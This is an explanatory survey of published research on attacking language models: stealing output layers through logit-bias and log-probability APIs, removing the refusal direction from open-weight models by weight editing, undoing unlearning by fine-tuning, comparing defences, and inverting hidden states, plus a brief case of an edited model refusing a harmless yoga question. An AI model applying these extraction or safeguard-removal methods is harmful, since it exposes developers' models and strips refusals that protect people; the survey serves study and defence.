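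Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned complete logit vectors. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let users set a logit bias, a number added to a token's logit to make that token more or less likely. Each request could include biases between −100 and 100 for up to 300 tokens.

A log-probability is a logit minus a normalising term that is the same for every token, so subtracting one log-probability from another removes the term. Suppose the four-token model has logits (2, 3, 5, −1) and the service returns only the top two log-probabilities. The attacker wants the logit of token 4, which is normally last. A bias of 10 raises it to 9, and the service returns about −0.02 for token 4 and −4.02 for token 3. Token 4 is now 4 ahead of token 3, so without the bias it would be 6 behind, which matches the difference between their original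 logits, −1 − 5.

If each reply includes five log-probabilities, the attacker can use one token as the reference and promote four others. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes 25,000 queries per prompt. This gives every logit relative to the reference token's, which is the most that probabilities can reveal. An attacker who wants only the hidden size can save money by measuring just slightly more tokens than there are hidden dimensions.

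The other group, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, used almost the same method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They also found that OpenAI's service could return slightly different probabilities for the same request, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They left the top two tokens unbiased in every query so that the gap between them would show which version had answered. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this precaution raised their estimated cost of finding the space of possible outputs from $512 to $2,724.

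An attacker could still have recovered logits under tighter limits on the bias. Suppose a service returns only the top token's log-probability and lets users lower a logit by exactly 1. Lowering another token's logit makes the top token slightly more likely, and the attacker can calculate the lowered token's probability from the size of the increase. The increase is tiny for rare tokens, so this method recovered logits to only about 6 bits of precision, compared with 23 bits for the reference-token method.

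### Rebuilding them from chosen tokens alone

An attacker doesn't need log-probabilities if the service accepts a logit bias and always chooses the token with the highest biased logit. In the example, the service chooses token 4 when its bias is 50, 25, 12.5 or 6.25, but not when it is 3.125. Further halving the interval converges on 6, the gap between the logits of tokens 3 and 4. After 20 queries, the error is below 0.0001.

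Testing one token at a time is slow, so Carlini and colleagues biased many tokens at once. Each reply then shows that the returned token's biased logit was at least as high as every other token's, which narrows the possible range for many logits. They chose the biases to give each token a roughly equal chance of being returned, because a reply the attacker can predict reveals little.

Without log-probabilities, the best version of the attack needed 3.7 queries per logit for 18 bits of precision. This is about 15 times as many as the reference-token method, which uses log-probabilities and needed only a quarter of a query per logit. A reply that names one of 300 tokens carries at most about 8 bits of information, which leaves little room for improvement. Under simplified assumptions, any method would need at least about three queries per logit at this precision.

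### The attack on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models available on 1 January 2024, with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that the hidden sizes they recovered were correct for all five models.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the full output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
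| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports recovering the whole final-layer weight matrix for both ada and babbage and checking each against the real weights. After correcting for G, the linear transformation that the attack cannot determine, the typical error was below 0.0007. On the open models, a randomly initialised matrix had a typical error of 0.02. The researchers did not extract the final layers of the other three models, to protect the weights.

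The researchers withheld the hidden sizes of the gpt-3.5-turbo models at OpenAI's request, but Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo based on their own queries.

Before they published, Carlini and colleagues notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also deleted the data they had extracted. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, changed their APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to a model. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities its API returned, which blocked the reference-token method.

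### The defences and their costs

OpenAI's change left users with both features but no longer let one influence the other. Carlini and colleagues considered several alternatives:

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | prevents it | users lose a way to steer or constrain the text |
| Let users ban tokens but not adjust their logits | prevents it | users lose finer control |
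| Allow logit bias or log-probabilities, but not both in one request | makes it about ten times as expensive | users who need both must do without |
| Add noise to the logits | makes the copy less accurate | outputs become less useful |
| Limit the number of biased requests per prompt | leaves too few logits to find the rank | the service must track queries across all its users |
| Look for suspicious queries | may catch it | needs better detectors than those available |
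| Add a wide non-linear layer before the logits | removes the low rank | the model needs a huge extra matrix |
| Add false hidden dimensions filled with noise | hides the true hidden size | outputs change very slightly |

Logit bias has legitimate uses that a ban would prevent. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes a way to adapt a model by adding the same set of biases at every step, without changing its weights. A list of banned tokens could not do this, because the method adjusts different tokens by different amounts.

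If the service based its request limit on the model's real hidden size, an attacker could discover that size by finding the limit. An attacker could also spread queries over many accounts, so the service would have to pool all users' query histories, which creates a privacy risk.

The extra layer would have to be wider than the vocabulary, so with 100,000 tokens, its final matrix alone would contain more than 10 billion weights. The false dimensions require far fewer weights. In a test on GPT-2 Small, they made the hidden size look like 1,024 instead of 768.

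The small errors introduced by storing a model's weights at lower precision don't protect the model. Carlini and colleagues reduced Llama-7B from 16 bits per weight to 8 and then to 4, and recovered the same hidden size from the same number of queries each time.

### What services still reveal

After the change, a user of OpenAI's API could still combine the two features, but more slowly. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), the API offered logit bias, the log-probability of the most likely token and the option of always choosing the top token. The user can calculate another token's log-probability by finding the smallest bias that makes that token win, then subtracting that bias from the top token's log-probability. This requires a separate search for each token.

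Access to log-probabilities has become rare. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, October 2025) reported that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered them, and only for a handful of models. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, said in August 2026 that parameter support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. An attacker therefore has to check each model separately, and a method that works on an old model may fail on its successor.

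### Rounding errors reveal the missing constant

Log-probabilities reveal the differences between logits but not their absolute values, so even a complete set leaves one number unknown for each prompt. In exact arithmetic, using logit bias cannot reveal the absolute values either.

However, computers round numbers. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that this rounding reveals the absolute values to an attacker who sees only the chosen tokens. The usual 32-bit format stores numbers with a fixed number of significant binary digits, so the spacing between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two. For example, the spacing is about 0.0000019 just below 32 and 0.0000038 just above.

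Chen and Gong give an example with two tokens, whose logits are either 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875. Both pairs have a gap of 2, so they give the same probabilities. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and about 4.0000014 to the second's, which should put the second token narrowly ahead in both cases.

| | Logits 30 and 28 | Logits 29.875 and 27.875 |
|---|---|---|
| First token with its bias | 32 | 31.875 |
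| Second token with its bias, before rounding | 32.0000014 | 31.8750014 |
| Second token with its bias, after rounding | 32 | 31.8750019 |
| Chosen token | first, if it has priority in a tie | second |

The coarser spacing above 32 erases the second token's lead, while the finer spacing below 32 preserves it. The attacker can repeat this comparison with other biases to find where a token's biased logit crosses a power of two, then subtract the bias from that power of two to get the original logit. If the attacker knows the logits' approximate range, this takes at most 52 queries, including two to select the tokens.

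Chen and Gong tested a version that searches for the range on vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three programs for running open models on one's own servers. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B, it recovered the exact logits for all 128 inputs on each program, averaging about 118 requests per input.

They also used chosen tokens alone to extract the complete output layer of a tiny story-writing model with 512 tokens and a hidden size of 64. Earlier attacks on log-probabilities could not detect a vector added to every row of W, because it shifts all the logits equally. The absolute logits made it possible to recover this vector. Each of the three extractions took at least 1.37 million token choices. Less than 2% of these were used to measure the absolute values, and the rest measured the gaps between logits. The new leak therefore adds relatively few token choices to an attack, but it does not reduce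 the number needed to measure the gaps.

The method assumes that a prompt gives exactly the same logits every time. On two small Pythia models, changing how many inputs the computer processed together shifted the logits slightly, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs differed as a result. A busy commercial service may group requests differently from moment to moment. Chen and Gong tested only servers they controlled, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a commercial one.

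The fix is to subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias. Both pairs in the example then become 0 and −2, so an attacker cannot use a bias to distinguish them. Subtracting after adding the bias would not undo the rounding. In tests designed to expose the leak, the fix removed all 2,578 differences seen with the original software. It changed none of the token choices under 9,216 random biases, but it changed 369 of 3,168 choices when the biases were set to produce near-ties. Chen and Gong were still preparing to notify the maintainers of the three programs when they published. The fix hides only the absolute values, so an attacker can still recover the gaps and carry out the 2024 attack.

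### What the layer is worth to an attacker

The output layer is a small part of a large model. In the largest original LLaMA, it has about 262 million of the 65 billion parameters, or 0.4% (a hidden size of 8,192 times a vocabulary of 32,000). An attacker cannot run the model with these weights alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it. They found no immediate practical consequences of learning the output layer, and left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on the original model's answers.

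A competitor can get some indication of a model's total number of parameters from its hidden size, because the two usually rise together. They can also learn from the logits which of two common normalisation methods the model uses. Companies keep this kind of architectural detail secret, but it would save a competitor little of the work of building a model.

Being able to get full probabilities with fewer queries is probably more useful. Once an attacker knows the space of possible outputs, a few thousand logits determine all the others, as two did in the four-token example. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would reduce the number of queries needed for each further set of probabilities from 20,000 to about 800. That helps with distillation and recovering hidden prompts, both of which can use full probabilities. The jailbreak searches described earlier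 need the log-probability of only one token, so they gain much less.

Customers can use the same information to test whether a provider is running the model it advertises or has changed it without notice, because each model has its own space of possible outputs. For this reason, Finlayson and colleagues suggested that providers might choose to leave the weakness in place.

### A signature that is hard to forge

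Anyone who has extracted this space can make up logits that fit it, which weakens it as evidence of where an output came from. The 2025 paper by Finlayson and colleagues uses a stricter test. Most language models normalise the final hidden state, which puts it on a sphere before any learned scaling. The remaining steps stretch and rotate the sphere, so the logits lie on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse.

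If the four-token model scales every hidden state to length 1, the squares of the first two logits must add up to 1. The logits (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, −0.2) meet this condition, but (2, 3, 5, −1) do not, even though both fit the original output matrix.

Finlayson and colleagues tried this on outputs from four open models, after adjusting them to fit each other's output spaces. The model that had produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The test could also distinguish the finished Olmo 2 model from a version saved shortly before its training ended.

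A forger would have to find the ellipse, which takes far more data than finding the output space. The number of logit vectors needed grows with the square of the hidden size, and the number of queries grows slightly faster than its cube. At September 2025 prices, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like gpt-4-turbo. A rough extrapolation from small tests suggests that fitting the ellipse for a model of that size would take thousands of years. The same obstacle stops an attacker from narrowing the unknown matrix G down to a rotation.

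A trusted third party who held the ellipse could use it to settle a dispute over whether a model produced a harmful reply. But this works only if someone has kept the log-probabilities, and anyone who alters them can erase the signature. A forger could also assemble a false reply from genuine outputs saved earlier, although the mismatch between each output and the text before it might reveal the forgery.

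### Beyond the last layer

The output layer restricts the logits at one position in a text. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a similar but approximate pattern across whole sequences. They built a table with a row for each of up to 10,000 prompts. Each row held the logits that the model gave to likely next tokens after various continuations of that prompt. For models from the OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba families, a matrix of much lower rank reproduced the table fairly well, and the output layer alone did not explain this. An untrained OLMo model lacked the pattern, which appeared early in training.

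Low rank means that one prompt's row is roughly a weighted sum of other prompts' rows. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate text for a prompt from the model's outputs on other prompts. At each step, they added the text generated so far to the other prompts, combined the resulting logits using the weights from that sum, and chose the next token. This worked even when the other prompts were meaningless shuffled tokens. On OLMo-1B, the results were closer to the model's normal output than an earlier training checkpoint's were.

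An attacker might use this to get past a filter that blocks harmful prompts, since the filter would receive only nonsense. But calculating the weights has so far required sending the target prompt to the model with various continuations, which the filter could block. Golowich and colleagues suggest calculating the weights on another model instead, but have not tested this.

In December 2025 the same researchers, Golowich, Liu and Shetty, proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that low rank can make an entire model learnable. Their algorithm builds an approximate copy in polynomial time if it can request the logits after any text it chooses. As with ReLU networks, it must choose its queries, because even a model of rank 2 can encode a problem that researchers believe is intractable from random samples alone. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on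 a small story-writing model, learned to produce readable but odd sentences, such as one in which a bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

The proof does not yet apply to the models that people use. It requires the error of the low-rank approximation to fall quickly as the rank d increases, in proportion to 1/d raised to a large power. On a model with about a billion parameters, Golowich and colleagues found that the error fell only in proportion to about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires multiplying the rank by about 1,000.

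## The refusal direction in open-weight language models

Someone who has downloaded a chatbot's weights can remove most of its refusals by editing the model itself, without searching for a prompt that gets past them. Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. In each one, a single direction in the space of hidden states largely controlled whether the model refused a request. Editing this direction out of the weights to remove refusals is called abliteration. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, notes that many abliterated models are available for download.

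### Measuring the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its hidden states between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They averaged the hidden states for each kind of instruction and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 5) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8).

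A real model gives one such vector for every layer and token position. The researchers tested them all on another 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

To remove the direction from a hidden state x, one subtracts the part of x that lies along r:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

For x = (5, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), r·x is 3, so x′ = (5, 0) − 3·(0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). The result is perpendicular to r, since 0.6·3.2 − 0.8·2.4 = 0. The subtraction doesn't change anything the model stores in directions perpendicular to r.

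The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token position sharply reduced refusals, and the models wrote unsafe replies. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The direction therefore controls refusal, but Arditi and colleagues point out that it may represent another concept, such as harm or danger.

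### Making the change once in the weights

Removing the direction at run time requires software that edits every hidden state as the model runs. Editing the weights once has the same effect, because the residual stream is the sum of a token's starting vector and the blocks' updates, each of which is a weight matrix W multiplied by activations z. If none of these vectors has a component along r, their sum has none either.

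Subtracting the part along r from the update W·z gives W·z − r(r·(W·z)), which equals (W − r rᵀ W)·z. The attacker can therefore calculate W′ = W − r rᵀ W in advance and save it in place of W. This method, called weight orthogonalisation, applies the projection formula to each column of W.

For example, let W have columns (5, 0) and (0, 5). Removing the part of each column along r gives (3.2, −2.4) and (−2.4, 1.8). For z = (1, 1), the original matrix outputs (5, 5), and removing the part along r leaves (0.8, −0.6). The edited matrix outputs (3.2 − 2.4, −2.4 + 1.8), which is also (0.8, −0.6). When every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream has been edited this way, the model gives the same replies as it would with the run-time correction.

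The table separates this edit from three other things that an attacker with the weights can do.

| Operation | What the attacker does | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | records hidden states as the model works | nothing |
| Overwriting activations | alters hidden states as the model works | nothing once the altered software stops |
| Editing weights | calculates new weights without training | the saved weights, which anyone can then copy |
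| Fine-tuning | trains the model further on chosen examples | the saved weights, and possibly what the model knows |

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by reading activations, tested it by overwriting those activations, and made the change permanent by editing the weights. Editing a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5 in computing. Unlike fine-tuning, the method required no examples of harmful answers.

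### Results with and without the system prompt

The researchers tested the edited models on the 159 HarmBench requests used in the earlier comparison of prompt attacks. The figures are percentage success rates.

| Model | With the default system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
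| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With the system prompt in place, optimising a separate suffix for each request with gradients succeeded 28% to 36% of the time on Llama-2, more often than the weight edit. On Qwen 7B and 14B, the two attacks worked about equally well, although the edit needs no new search for each request. The column without the system prompt better shows what an attacker with the weights can achieve, because that attacker can leave the prompt out. Qwen's system prompt is minimal, unlike Llama-2's, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the prompts' wording alone did not explain the difference between the model families.

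The edited models kept most of their abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by −1.4 to +1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points for all five models. Some of its questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

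One possible source of side effects is that the edit also changes harmless hidden states. In the two-number example, the harmless average (1, 1) has a part of length 1.4 along r, which the edit sets to zero. Young cites a later method that accounts for this offset.

Removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable. In one study that Young cites, removing a single direction raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

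### Why refusal might depend on so few directions

Surprisingly, a single direction affects refusals of requests on topics as different as weapons, fraud and hate speech. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this partly to the way refusals begin. When a developer trains a model to refuse, the gradient pushes the final hidden state towards the vector for the first token of the refusal. If nearly every refusal in the training data starts with "I", the gradient pushes in much the same direction whatever the request is about.

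Labunets measures this concentration by stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. It equals 1 when all the variation lies along one direction. For a table recording the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is therefore 1 if every refusal starts with the same token, and 4 if refusals are split evenly among four first tokens.

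OLMo-2 1B is a small open model whose developers also published earlier versions. The base model rarely refused, and removing the refusal direction had little effect. After the first stage of chat training, the model had a working refusal direction. Across 60 harmful prompts, the shifts in hidden states that accompanied refusal had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

Labunets then trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different tokens that opened the refusals from one to 16. He stopped training each copy when it refused about 60% of the time. Copies trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank and kept more of their refusals when he removed a single direction. He did not try removing several directions at once, and he considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

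### One direction, several or a cone

Researchers disagree about whether a single direction is an adequate description of refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They looked for whole cones of directions, each of which would control refusal. A cone consists of every vector

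λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are perpendicular basis vectors and the λ's are zero or positive, but not all zero. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative.

"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model it tested. It checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and removing them, one at a time, from the model's activations. More of these directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

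Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. Suppose a hidden state has amounts a = 3 and b = 1 along two perpendicular directions, and a later layer adds max(0, a) to b. Normally b becomes 4, but if an attacker removes a first, b stays at 1, so removing one direction also weakens the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions where removing one didn't change the strength of the other at any layer. They found several that controlled refusal, although each additional one worked less well. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together suppressed refusal better than removing the difference between averages.

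This is good evidence that the original direction is not the only one. It doesn't show how many separate mechanisms exist, because the researchers trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which they had generated using the original direction.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of harmful requests, tasks a model cannot perform, questions with missing information, and harmless requests that only sounded dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees.

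Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often a model refused. As the strength increased, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as a moral objection or a statement that the model has no body. The results at lower strengths are better evidence that the directions affect refusal rates similarly, because at the highest strengths the models refused nearly everything.

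Removing directions revealed larger differences. Removing a direction calculated from one kind of refusal turned between 0% and 74% of refusals into answers, depending on the kind and the model. Removing a single direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 70% to 87% into answers. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds share a core and also have features of their own. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) describes refusal differently, as occupying a continuous region covered by several closely aligned directions, and identifies multiple directions for suppressing it.

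These findings are compatible if removing one well-chosen direction can suppress most refusals, even if that direction doesn't contain everything that leads to them. Young similarly argues that finding several dimensions does not prove an attacker has to remove them all. The number of directions matters more to defenders, because a defence against the removal of one direction may fail if an attacker can use another.

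### Whether newer models resist removal

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), a newer attack, does not remove directions. It adjusts each chosen weight matrix so that the matrix's outputs for harmful prompts resemble its outputs for harmless ones. ARA's developer reported that removing directions increasingly fails on recent models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, using 972 harmful prompts that were not used to choose the edits.

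After direction-based edits, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. After ARA, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 above. Only the increase for OLMo under direction-based edits was clearly larger than the variation between runs. The increase for Gemma came from one set of prompts about malicious code and reversed on public test sets. Young ran ARA only once per model and gave every method the same limited search budget, so the results do not show what a more persistent attacker could achieve.

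An edit may also work less well on a newer model for reasons unrelated to safety training. Some architectures rescale a block's output after the last matrix multiplication, which can bring back a component along r after the edit has removed it. In the earlier example, doubling the first coordinate of (3.2, −2.4) gives (6.4, −2.4), which has a component of length 1.92 along r. Later layers can also partly compensate for a change in earlier ones.

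### A comparison of seven defences

In November 2026, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at the bank JPMorgan Chase published the largest comparison of defences so far (*INSEP*, 2026). They tested their own defence and six others against five attacks on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edited weights, and the fifth supplied the start of the model's reply.

INSEP makes the direction harder to measure. It trains a small set of added weights to reduce the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the difference between their averages:

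separation = (difference between the two means)² / (sum of the two variances)

If the means along r are 8 and 2 and the variances are 4 and 5, the separation is 36/9 = 4. Moving the means to 5.5 and 4.5 reduces it to about 0.11. Shrinking every hidden state would not help, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor. INSEP also trains the model to keep its original refusals and ordinary answers, since a model that cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones cannot refuse selectively.

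The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. Harm measures, from 0 to 1, how far the attacked model complied with harmful requests. The basic attack is the weight edit by Arditi and colleagues, and the automated attack searches over many possible edits.

| Defence | What it does | Harm, basic attack | Harm, automated attack | Coherent replies | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% | 0.47 |
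| INSEP | makes the direction harder to measure | 0.05 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.86 |
| ART | trains refusal to survive removal of the direction | 0.16 | 0.60 | 98% | 0.61 |
| Booster | protects against harmful fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.77 | 99% | 0.55 |
| LAT | trains the model on disturbed activations | 0.61 | 0.86 | 87% | 0.52 |
| RR | redirects hidden states on harmful requests | 0.80 | 0.91 | 99% | 0.46 |
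| AMRA | disguises the refusal signal | 0.04 | 0.05 | 54% | 0.42 |
| ReFAT | trains refusal with the direction removed | 0.73 | 0.85 | 99% | 0.29 |

AMRA had the lowest average harm, but only 54% of its replies were coherent and only 53% answered the question. The overall score is the product of 1 minus the average harm, the lowest of three measures of reply quality, and the share of its original score on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) that the model keeps. For AMRA this is roughly 0.94 × 0.53 × 0.85, or 0.42, which is lower than the score with no defence.

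Other defences failed in similar ways on other models. LAT reduced harm to 0.003 on Llama-3.2-1B, but the model then refused 86% of harmless requests. On six of the eight models, at least one other defence achieved lower harm than INSEP, but only by making the model worse. INSEP had the highest overall score on all eight, averaging 0.80 compared with 0.56 for the next best, RR.

Brugere and colleagues developed INSEP, one of the defences they compared, and ran the others at their published settings. Tuning improved most of the defences. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best rival scored 0.76 after tuning, slightly below INSEP's 0.78 under the strongest attack against it.

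In Brugere and colleagues' tests, the attacker measured the refusal direction with prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, although they report that the defence also held when the attacker used separate prompts. They did not test fine-tuning or an attacker who uses optimisation to find a new direction in the defended model. Attackers can also evade detectors that read activations.

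### Other defences from 2026

Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, tested an idea close to INSEP's. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to bring its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts closer together while keeping its outputs similar to the original model's. They then removed one direction at a time, remeasuring after each removal, until the model refused clearly fewer than 30% of harmful prompts. This took four directions on the original model and 11 on the defended one.

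That search left out the last fifth of the layers, as the original method did. When the search included those layers, three directions were enough for the defended model, while 20 were not enough for the original model. The training seems to have moved the refusal signal towards layers that the standard attack leaves out. An attack that optimised four directions together also reduced refusals to 22% on the defended model, compared with 31% on the original. INSEP's evaluation avoids this problem with layer selection by letting the attacker choose among all layers, but it did not include a comparable optimised attack.

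With or without the defence, a simple linear test on the hidden states could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones with about 99% accuracy. Merchan and colleagues argue that a model needs this information to refuse selectively. They add that the computation needed to remove several directions instead of one is not a large barrier for someone who has the weights.

AMRA showed modest benefits in its own evaluation. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) reports that AMRA raised post-attack refusal by 2.16 points on Llama-3-8B with little loss of general knowledge. On Gemma-2-9B the gain was 14.70 points, but the model lost more of its usefulness and produced harmful output about as often as before.

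*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a different defence, which a developer applies before releasing a model. It adds a strong false signal as a decoy, so the attacker measures and removes that signal and leaves refusal in place. Young reports that it reduced the success rate of an automated attack on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%. Brugere and colleagues did not include this defence in their evaluation, which they finished before its release.

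A defence can look much stronger in its first evaluation than in later ones. Young cites a result in which ReFAT, a method of adversarial training against removal of the refusal direction, reduced attack success on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. When Brugere and colleagues tested ReFAT on Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered harm only from 0.80 to 0.73. The models and measures differ, so the second result does not refute the first, but it gives little reason to expect ReFAT to protect other models as well as it protected Llama-3-8B.

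### Fine-tuning as an attack

The decoy defence is designed to stop edits that need no training, but an attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning takes more computation and a set of examples, but the attacker doesn't have to know where refusal is represented, because training adjusts whichever weights reduce the loss. It can also restore knowledge that a developer has tried to remove, whereas removing a refusal direction only makes the model more likely to use the knowledge it still has.

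Che and colleagues fine-tuned models that had each gone through one of eight unlearning methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. For every method that left the model useful, they recovered more than 30 percentage points on a test of that knowledge within 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points. They also tested models trained to refuse, and every safety-tuning method was vulnerable to some form of tampering.

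These experiments used only versions of Llama-3-8B. *TamperBench* (2026) provides standard tests that researchers can run on other models, including fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless data. It measures both harm and usefulness after each attack, so that researchers don't mistake a broken model for a safe one.

### What tests through prompts can establish

An auditor with black-box access can run test questions, write attacks by hand and try prompts developed on other models. Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit, because the auditor can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and cannot study the model's parts separately. With white-box access, an auditor can also use gradients to guide attacks, change activations, inspect the model's internal workings and fine-tune it.

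Prompt tests give only a lower bound on how often attacks can succeed. Someone with the weights can use every prompt too, so their highest possible success rate is at least as high as that of an attacker limited to prompts. If an auditor's best prompt attack succeeds at rate s, both maximum rates are at least s, but the test sets no upper limit on either. Che and colleagues note that Meta's safety testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly did not include tampering.

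They also examined whether tampering tests could give a more cautious estimate of p. On 64 of 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of their five prompt attacks. On 60 of the 65, it did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what attacks unavailable to the testers could recover, but the exceptions show that it does not guarantee an upper limit on p. It does not guarantee one on w either, since a different training set or a later method might recover more.

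Prompt tests still provide evidence that inspecting the weights cannot. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it shows how the system behaves in use. In a closed chatbot, the system includes any filters around the model, but someone who steals the weights can run the model without those filters.

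## Recovering a user's text from hidden states and caches

A language model turns a user's text into millions of numbers, and the company running the model often stores those numbers or sends them elsewhere. An app may run the first few layers on a phone and send the hidden states to a server. A search service may keep one vector for each document, and a chatbot's servers keep intermediate results between messages. An attacker who can read these numbers and has the model's weights can usually work out the text, so keeping the text itself on the phone or protected server is a weaker privacy safeguard than engineers often assume.

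### Different prompts give different hidden states

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that two different prompts almost never end in the same hidden state, which matters because exact recovery would be impossible if they did. This holds even though some steps in a transformer lose information when considered separately. Normalisation, for instance, gives almost the same output for a vector and for one twice as long.

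A toy model with three tokens, a, b and c, whose values are 1, 2 and 4, shows why. At each position, the model multiplies the previous state by a weight w and adds the new token's value. The prompt "bac" ends in the state 2w² + w + 4, and "ccb" ends in 4w² + 4w + 2. The difference is 2w² + 3w − 2, which is zero only if w is 0.5 or −2. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either.

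The proof for transformers follows the same pattern. The difference between two prompts' hidden states is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like the two points above. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing, for any two prompts, weights that give them different hidden states. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the set of weights that give any two of them the same hidden state also has no volume. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient descent step almost never squeezes a region with volume into a set with none.

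The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the kind behind most chatbots. It assumes smooth activation functions, random initial weights and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. An engineer could still deliberately cause collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer and to Adam, a widely used training method, but excludes clipped gradients and low-precision updates, which are both common.

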